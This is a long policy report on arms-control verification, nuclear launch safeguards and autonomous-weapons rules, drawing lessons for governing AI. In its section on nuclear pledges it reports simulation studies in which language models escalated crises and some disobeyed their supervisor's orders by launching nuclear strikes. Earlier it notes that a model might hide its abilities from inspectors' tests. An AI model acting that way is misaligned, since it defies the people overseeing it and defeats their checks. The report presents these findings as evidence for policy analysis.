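The convention has a much stronger tool for such cases, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and it cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, at least 31, vote to do so. The inspectors secure the site, log vehicles as they leave and must get inside within 108 hours of arriving in the country.

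No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. Tucker lists several reasons. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence to justify the request. If it names the wrong building, the inspectors will find nothing and the cheat will look innocent. The accused can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's own sensitive sites. Many governments prefer to raise suspicions privately, and the longer they go without requesting an inspection, the more hostile the first request will seem. The United States publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violations but did not request an inspection in any of them.

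Syria was the best test, because few governments doubted that it was cheating. In 2013 the council even created a special power for Syria, under which inspectors would visit any site that a member named and the council could not intervene. No member used that power either. Trapp thinks governments feared the political risks and worried that a botched inspection would discredit the tool. Two years after the Douma attack, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still treated a request as without precedent.

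The OPCW instead sent missions that Syria had agreed to. This got inspectors into the country, but the members had never negotiated rules for these missions, which made it easier for Russia and Syria to dispute their methods. Britain was just as cautious after the Salisbury poisoning. It treated the poisoning as a crime, asked the OPCW to confirm the chemical's identity and never formally challenged Russia over an undeclared programme.

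The OPCW's staff "cannot initiate any investigation", its director-general told the council in *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). Inspectors visit about 200 industrial plants a year because these visits involve no accusation. Challenge inspections, which require one member to accuse another, have not been used in 29 years. The accuser bears all the diplomatic consequences of a request, while every other member shares the benefit. The threat of a challenge inspection did not deter Assad's government, though it may have deterred others.

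Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, in which unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection without anyone having to make an accusation. Governments would still have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual, and a powerful one could still refuse entry.

### What would work for AI companies

Declaration thresholds would carry over to AI fairly easily. A government could make companies declare any training run above a certain amount of computing, with closer inspection of the largest, much as the schedules do for chemicals. Companies already track their computing because they pay for it. Keeping the threshold in the right place would be harder, because a given amount of training compute produces a more capable model as algorithms improve, whereas a tonne of thiodiglycol makes as much mustard gas today as it did in 1997.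 The chemical lists went 23 years without a change. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle for AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, so an AI treaty would need a faster way to update its lists.

Managed access also looks useful. A company could let inspectors choose machines at random in a data centre while keeping its model weights and code hidden, as long as it offered other proof that it was obeying the limits. But the timetable for challenge inspections would not work for AI. Up to five days can pass between the first warning and entry, and the inspectors outside are allowed to search departing vans but not people. These rules are tolerable when the evidence is a tank of nerve agent, which is hard to move and leaves traces, but in the same time someone could copy a model's weights to another country or carry them out on a drive.

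AI inspectors have no good equivalent of chemical analysis. Sarin has a fixed structure, so two laboratories can test the same soil independently and get the same answer. Its impurities can also link an attack to a particular stockpile, as they did at Khan Shaykhun. A cluster of AI chips can train a medical model one month and a cyberweapon the next, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, and the chips look the same afterwards. Inspectors would have to test what the model can do, and a low score might only mean that they had asked the wrong questions or that the model was hiding its abilities.

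Such tests require experts who are hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years, so it loses experienced people even in a field where companies compete for them far less.

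## What comparisons across many treaties show

The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are only a handful of cases, and each had its own politics. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) looked for wider patterns by pooling the existing statistical studies of treaties on every subject, and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

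### Most treaties miss their aims

The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 reported results in enough detail to combine, and these covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* set out the planned comparisons in advance, which left the team less room to pick the ones that came out well.

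The studies measured different things, such as trade and child labour, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). If a treaty appears to cut child labour by 4 percentage points and the standard error is 2, the Z-statistic is 2, just above the usual threshold of 1.96 for ruling out chance. A Z-statistic indicates how confident one can be that an effect exists, but not how large or valuable it is.

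Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few seemed to do harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child later had worse human rights records and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because they expect no consequences for breaking them. Alternatively, people may have looked harder for abuses after a country signed, and so found more.

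The team also compared treaties with and without procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Among treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, told the magazine Nautilus that enforcement meant the possibility of a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. Examples include fines and expulsion from a treaty's governing body.

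This seems to favour Gan's view, that a treaty depends on enforcement, over the view in *The Manhattan Trap*, that it depends on trust. But governments accept penalties most readily when they already mean to comply, so a penalty clause may be a sign of commitment rather than its cause. The review also left out treaties between only two countries, such as SALT, INF, START and New START. No court could punish a violator of those treaties, but each side could respond by building more missiles. And a finding of no measurable effect may simply mean that there are too few good studies, a weakness that Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge.

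Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also did better, perhaps because each additional government can insist on weakening the text. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports that the effects were largest when measured from signing, much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from entry into force. Hoffman concludes that treaties work mainly by changing norms during the negotiations. The nuclear test ban treaty fits this view, since most countries observe it even though it has never entered into force. But governments may also sign treaties that require what they have already decided to do.

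### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did far better than the average environmental treaty. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in fridges, spray cans and insulating foam. *Lessons for COP30*, whose assessment of environmental treaties is otherwise pessimistic, credits it with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide.

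Countries had strong reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and the ban later covered products that contained them, so a country that stayed out to keep making CFCs would have had fewer and fewer customers. Rich members also paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to other chemicals. Substitutes were already in development, and companies such as DuPont could expect to sell them once the old chemicals were illegal. Countries can still have fridges without CFCs, whereas a government that gives up a more capable AI model loses what that model could do.

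Scientists discovered the best-known violation by sampling the air. Under the Montreal Protocol, production of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make foam, should have ended worldwide by 2010. Its concentration in the atmosphere was falling, but more slowly after 2012. In 2018 scientists calculated that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year. The following year another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Campaigners had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. China's government cracked down, and emissions soon fell sharply.

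Scientists took about five years to detect the new emissions and could locate only part of them, because few monitoring stations were close enough to the sources. The producers also appear to have been private companies, which China could punish without admitting that the state had cheated. The same approach would not have worked against a government that had ordered the production itself.

### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop anyone?

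CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 statistical studies of the NPT. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

The main difficulty in comparing a treaty's members with non-members is that countries choose whether to join. Imagine 100 countries, of which 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 want them. All 80 join the treaty, along with 5 of the 20. Even if the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, only 5 of its 85 members (6%) will seek a bomb, compared with all 15 of the countries outside, so the treaty will appear to work.

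Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on its circumstances. They then paired members with non-members that had been about as likely to join and were similar in other ways. Among these pairs, the chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

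Matching can account only for what researchers can measure, and governments that want nuclear weapons try to hide their intentions. Two countries that look alike in the data may therefore have very different aims. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this problem and found that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. There are also few nuclear programmes to study, and their start and end dates are often uncertain, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the findings.

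CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. The treaty probably reduced proliferation, but by less than the nearly sixfold gap suggests, because countries that secretly wanted a bomb were more likely to stay out. It can also restrain a country that joined willingly but whose later leaders want nuclear weapons. Those leaders would have to expel the inspectors or leave the treaty, and either step would alert other countries.

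### How often anyone checks

Inspections like the IAEA's are unusual. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in an Uppsala University database and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Others relied on consultations or on reports that nobody checked. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. The 2002 treaty in which the United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed warheads had no verification of its own and relied on START's inspections.

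Wan and colleagues think strong verification requires both sides to trust each other while feeling very vulnerable, as the superpowers did late in the Cold War. Their count gives minor and major agreements equal weight. Some limits also need little oversight because violations are easy to see.

In *Trust but Quantify*, a second Uppsala team, Wan, Miars and colleagues, rated how thoroughly 31 agreements provide for verification, on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the most weight to the number of checks and how much inspectors may see, followed by whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover, from development to destruction. They gave less weight to the inspectors' independence and the use of satellites.

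| Agreement | Members | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START | United States and Soviet Union | 58.7 |
| New START | United States and Russia | 56.8 |
| INF | United States and Soviet Union | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran and six other countries | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights over members' territory) | More than 30 countries | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Most countries | 18.8 |
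| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | More than 90 countries | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the biological convention shows that the link is weak. The team attributes the high scores of the American–Soviet treaties to politics. Both sides had much to fear from cheating, and each could demand as much access as it gave.

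The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, and some of the scores look odd. The Antarctic Treaty gets only 17.4, although its main members may send observers to any station on the continent at any time. The scores also measure a treaty's provisions, not whether countries follow them, so New START would still have scored 56.8 after Russia stopped admitting inspectors.

The number of members also affects who inspects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the countries themselves carry out 95% of inspections and similar checks in two-party treaties. In treaties with more members, an international organisation is responsible for 47.4% of these provisions. If each pair of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members had to arrange its own inspections, there would be 18,528 arrangements. A shared inspectorate avoids this, and its findings are harder for a government to dismiss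 as a rival's propaganda. International inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as national ones.

### What the inspectors caught

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which include IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol and the test-ban sensors as well as the systems used for the missile treaties. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. Under the original IAEA safeguards, Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities without the inspectors noticing. Other countries discovered these programmes, or the governments running them gave them up, before any produced a bomb.

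No country is known to have tried to take enough nuclear material for a bomb from a plant under full IAEA safeguards. This suggests that inspections deterred cheating where inspectors could look, but some governments cheated elsewhere.

The stronger systems have faced few serious attempts to cheat. Baker found only one country, Iran, that had apparently pursued nuclear weapons while applying the Additional Protocol, and Iran denies wanting a bomb. The three missile treaties also produced only one allegation of serious secret cheating, over Russia's 9M729 missile. A system that caught only half of all cheats would still have a 25% chance of catching both.

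The test-ban network has a longer record. It detected all six North Korean tests, and a network that detected only 60% of such explosions would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. But all the tests came from one country, and none was as small as the explosion that the United States accuses China of carrying out in 2020.

Baker thinks there are probably few undiscovered violations in the nuclear record, because a bomb meant to deter enemies or bring prestige is more useful if others know about it. New governments also sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. The first reason is weaker for AI, since a state could secretly use a model for research or hacking.

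### The trade-off between transparency and security

Governments rarely agree to strong verification, which is puzzling if it works. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by Coe and Vaynman (2019), whose work *The Manhattan Trap* cites, attributes this to the military secrets that inspectors may learn. The more usual explanation is that governments fear cheating, but inspections could relieve that fear.

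Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that wants to stop it. In each period, secret arming succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is worth *G* more to the arming state than what it would get if the deal collapsed, and each attempt costs *k*. If an attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability *τ*. *S* is the value that both states together gain from keeping the deal and avoiding an arms race or war. It is the most that the other state could offer for compliance and withdraw as a punishment. Ignoring a small discount for future payoffs, the deal can hold only if:

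[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the expected loss from discovery, which happens when the other state detects an attempt or when a successful one becomes known. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. If *λ* is 10%, *G* is 20, *k* is 0.2 and *S* is 4, the right side is 1.8 and the left side is 0.4 + 3.6*τ*, so the chance of detection must be at least 39%.

If satellites and spies can provide that chance of detecting cheating, the states don't need inspectors. If they provide only a 20% chance, inspectors have to make up the difference. But the inspectors may also learn where the air defences are, or which officers might join a coup. If this knowledge would let the inspecting state gain more from an attack than from keeping the deal, the other state cannot safely admit them. When every level of access is either too little to deter cheating or too much to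 be safe, no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They conclude that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on limits that nobody could inspect. The main success of that period was a limit on large warships, because spies could verify compliance. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections only when these seemed to carry little risk.

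This explains why better technology may not help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can improve both monitoring and espionage. Other explanations for failed talks include domestic politics and the hope of military superiority. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to achieve it cheaply by agreement. They seem to overlook that a state that expects to win a race outright may not find any offer good enough.

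### Which technologies are hardest to limit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the trade-off between inspection and secrecy depends partly on the technology. If its military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need more access to tell them apart. If it is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, that access reveals more secrets. The study covers 24 military technologies, some divided into periods, for a total of 29 cases.

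| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with satellite checks and later inspections | Warships, tanks, aircraft: agreements with intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **They are hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

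The best evidence comes from technologies that changed. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets to launch satellites. The United States demanded inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while larger space rockets stood on launch pads. The United States could now tell the two apart by satellite, and it stopped asking for inspections.

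Space technology changed in the opposite direction. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit when American intelligence could readily identify Soviet satellites. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair or destroy it, and armed forces and companies came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted limits to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States thought inspections would reveal too much.

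Only five of the 29 cases combine military and civilian versions that look alike with many uses, and one of them, biotechnology, produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe still count it as support for their theory because nobody can verify compliance. A critic could fairly reply that the theory predicts weak treaties better than it predicts the absence of treaties.

AI in general belongs with cyber weapons and drones, since the same model can serve a hospital or an army. The largest training sites may be closer to nuclear plants if states can keep them separate from military computing, as *The Manhattan Trap* proposes. Inspectors would still need to look closely to learn what the chips were doing, but they would see fewer unrelated secrets. According to War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements also rested partly on each side's acceptance that it could not escape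 the other's weapons. A government that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly on power has less reason to accept limits, however well inspectors could check them.

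## Human control over the launch of nuclear weapons

A government can decide who may fire its own weapons without a treaty. Nuclear-armed states required human approval decades before AI safety became a widespread concern, so nuclear command is the longest record of keeping a human in the loop. It is a hard test of human oversight because the person who decides may have only minutes and learns nearly everything about an attack from machines.

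### Two people and a coded lock

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or the equipment that launches it. Each person must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other departs from it. In an American launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers check that an order is genuine and then turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in a second launch centre normally has to do the same before any missile leaves its silo.

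Coded locks called permissive action links are meant to keep anyone who has a nuclear weapon from using it without authority. In 1960, visiting members of Congress found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft in Europe, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. Two years later, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. A locked weapon will not arm until someone enters a code held by higher commanders, and later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

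Commanders have sometimes worried more about delay than about misuse. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that the US Air Force kept the unlocking code for its missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this. Britain's missile submarines have no such lock, so their crews could still fire if an attack had destroyed London.

Neither measure protects against a mistaken order. In the United States, only the president can order a launch, and nobody else has to agree. Officers further down the chain of command confirm that the order came from the president, but it is not their job to check whether the warning behind it was true.

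### The minutes between warning and decision

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and much less if a submarine fires it from near the coast. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes how much warning American systems could give during the Cold War.

| Warning system | What it detected | Warning time |
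|---|---|---|
| Long-range radars, early 1960s | Missiles approaching North America | About 15 minutes |
| Radars for submarine missiles, late 1960s | Launches off the North American coast | 3–7 minutes |
| Infrared satellites, from the early 1970s | The heat of a missile launch | 25–30 minutes |

Several steps have to fit into that time. Officers at NORAD, the American–Canadian command that watches for attacks, first spend a few minutes judging whether the warning is real. If they think it may be, they bring other commanders into a conference call, and someone alerts the president. In the late 1970s, the president then had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The order must then reach the crews, who need a few more minutes to launch their missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them.

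A president can also wait to respond to a nuclear attack, because submarines at sea would survive it. But in the late 1970s American war plans gained an option to launch while an attack was still on its way. Blair thought this weakened an older safeguard of first confirming that the attack was real.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Documents that the National Security Archive later released put the number of incoming missiles at 1,400. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The screens matched only because NORAD's computers fed all of them, but *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that the match made a local fault seem unlikely. A simulated attack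 that staff were using to test the computers had got into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. The alarm ended when officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a launch. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained secretly to President Jimmy Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

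The alarm of 3 June 1980 began with a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent SAC and the Pentagon messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally 000. The faulty equipment replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages reported 2 submarine-launched missiles and then 200. SAC ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The sensors again showed nothing unusual, and commanders stood the crews down. Three days later the error recurred while NORAD was trying to find its cause, and SAC took the same precautions. Technicians suspected the chip but could not make it fail again in tests.

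According to a well-known story, one of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report a launch of 250 Soviet missiles, and soon afterwards raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates's account points to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates the call to June 1980. The aide's notes, published in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call happened as Brzezinski described it, and Brzezinski may have combined the two alarms in his memory.

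Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, told him after the June alarms to expect more malfunctions, but saw "no chance" of an irreversible step because people would always check what the computers reported. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, was less confident. He argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night or the two countries had been in a crisis. Checking a warning against sensor data also works only if the data are correct. According to other documents from the National Security Archive, a radar in Oregon had registered an object falling from space as a submarine-launched missile on 3 October 1979.

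### What Stanislav Petrov's decision proves

The best-known false alarm happened on the Soviet side. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the new satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The computer rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a malfunction. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

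Petrov had several reasons for doubt. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would only provoke retaliation. He had worked on the warning system as an engineer and knew that the military had rushed it into service. Staff who examined the satellite's visual images could not see a missile. Petrov did not wait for ground radars, which would have needed several minutes to detect any missiles and later found none. He said afterwards that he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even.

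Petrov's decision is weaker evidence that a human in the loop prevents disaster than people often suggest. He made the right call under terrible pressure, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. But his job was to report an attack, and he had no power to launch anything. If he had passed the warning on, senior officers and the Soviet leader could still have doubted it. Petrov also thought that his colleagues, career soldiers without his engineering background, might have reported an attack. If he was right, the safeguard depended on who was on shift.

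The record is also biased, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. Historians would therefore find a string of successes whether the safeguard was excellent or mediocre. Even without that bias, three alarms are too few to show much. If people wrongly accepted one alarm in five, they would still have a 51% chance of getting through three without a disaster. The steps people took in response to each alarm are more informative. In 1979 and 1980 people launched aircraft or started bomber engines before they learned that the warning was false, but nobody took an irreversible step.

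The cases also show that a person needs a reason to doubt a machine in order to overrule it, and that reason differed from case to case. Petrov's main reason, that there were too few missiles, would not have helped at NORAD in 1979, when the screens showed a massive attack. The officers there needed sensors that the faulty computer had not affected. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. Officers had a reason for doubt that did not depend on radar, since the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

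In each case people had information from outside the part of the system that had failed. An AI model that merged satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence into a single assessment could leave an officer with nothing separate to check it against. A model that used separate data to flag reasons to doubt the main warning could instead give the officer an additional check.

### Perimeter and the case for partial automation

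The Soviet Union automated more of the process. Its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so in the 1980s Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, the leadership had to switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the political and military leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders in flight directly to the missiles in their silos.

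Perimeter left the launch decision to human officers, but they would have had little basis for refusing because they could not have reached a superior and would have known about the war only from the system's sensors. Blair was uneasy that so few people would have held launch orders "with so much automation".

A serious argument for Perimeter is that automating the last step could have given the leader more time. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait when a warning is ambiguous. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not discourage an American first strike. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

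### Pledges to keep people in control

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on narrower wording, to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2022 promise covers an AI system that alerts a president to an attack under way, but the 2024 wording arguably does not, because such a system helps to inform the decision without making it.

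Congress wrote a similar principle into the US defence act for 2025, which made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for a positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A stricter bill from 2023, which did not pass, would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control over nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is not legally binding, and it asks governments to share details only voluntarily and without compromising their security.

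The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises the reasons these governments gave. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the resolution covered too few of the risks and overlooked differences in how states run their command systems and what they disclose.

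Three of the opponents thus voted against a principle they had announced themselves. They may have objected more to being told what to do than to the principle. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, also links the American vote to Trump's aim of winning a global race for AI dominance.

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. In that autumn's disarmament debate, India, which had abstained the year before, endorsed the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the parties' meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

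### Why nobody can check the pledges

Inspectors under New START could count covered objects on a missile. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that arms control has relied on physical measurements like this, which are not available for AI. Satellite images cannot show what software runs in a command bunker. Even if inspectors could examine the software, its owner could replace it after they left. Governments also have unusually strong reasons to refuse such access, since an enemy who knew how launch orders travel could try to block them. This is an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

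Full access would not settle what counts as control. Mennesson and Harjani point out that governments have yet to define human control or oversight in these systems. If a president has five minutes, sees one recommendation from a machine and approves it, a human has made the decision and the pledge has been kept. Automation bias makes approval more likely, and having little time makes it harder to look for contrary evidence.

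Armed forces already use AI in the stages before a launch decision. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyse vast streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) warns that the speed AI brings may endanger human oversight of war plans as well as launch decisions.

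Experiments give some reason to worry about a model's advice. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, though peaceful moves were more common. Xu and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. These models are well out of date, and a role-playing game with no real consequences is a poor guide to how a purpose-built military system would behave, but the studies do show that a model can recommend or take extreme action without anyone asking it to.

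### What could make the pledges worth having

A pledge that nobody can verify may still hold if breaking it brings little benefit. In Gan's model, each country gains by secretly racing ahead. A government gains much less by letting a machine start a nuclear war, because it would give up control over its most important decision and a malfunction could destroy its own country. The pledges therefore resemble the trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*, where each side mainly needs reassurance. The exception is a government that expects an attack to kill its leaders, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter. Submarines and other forces that can survive a first strike reduce such a government's motive to automate launch more than a promise does.

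Pledges can also influence decisions within a government. An officer or engineer who objects to a new automated system can point to a published policy, and a legislature can ask how the system complies with it. This works better when the policy is specific, for example if it requires that two different kinds of sensor confirm an attack and that officers can see each sensor's data separately. The people who run the system could then check that the rule was in force, although outsiders still could not.

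Giving leaders more time would address the weakness the wording leaves open. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). If a country stored its warheads apart from its missiles, no false alarm could lead to a launch within minutes, and inspectors could check where the warheads were without seeing any software. Nuclear powers that keep missiles ready to fire have resisted this, arguing that stored warheads would be easier to destroy in a surprise attack and that both sides would rush to put them back on missiles in a crisis.

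## Human control over autonomous weapons

An air campaign requires thousands of decisions about what to hit, whereas a leader may never have to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Autonomous weapons take over some of these targeting decisions. Once a person activates one, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Such weapons do not have to use AI. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

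### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It distinguishes three kinds of weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* compares these with the more familiar description of humans as in, on or out of the loop.

| Category | Who selects the target | Rough equivalent | Example |
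|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Human in the loop | A homing missile fired at a chosen target |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can override it | Human on the loop | A missile-defence system in automatic mode |
| Autonomous | The weapon | No human in or on the loop | A drone that searches an area for radars and attacks them |

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not say how much judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. A commander could comply by deciding where and for how long to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. If the weapon cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or ask the operator for further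 input. The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported when the revised version came out.

The main safeguard in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is a review by senior officials. Before formal development of a weapon begins, the under-secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before troops receive it, the under-secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone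 through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The 2023 text still appears to be in force, but it may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version was public by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, was calmer, telling Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change".

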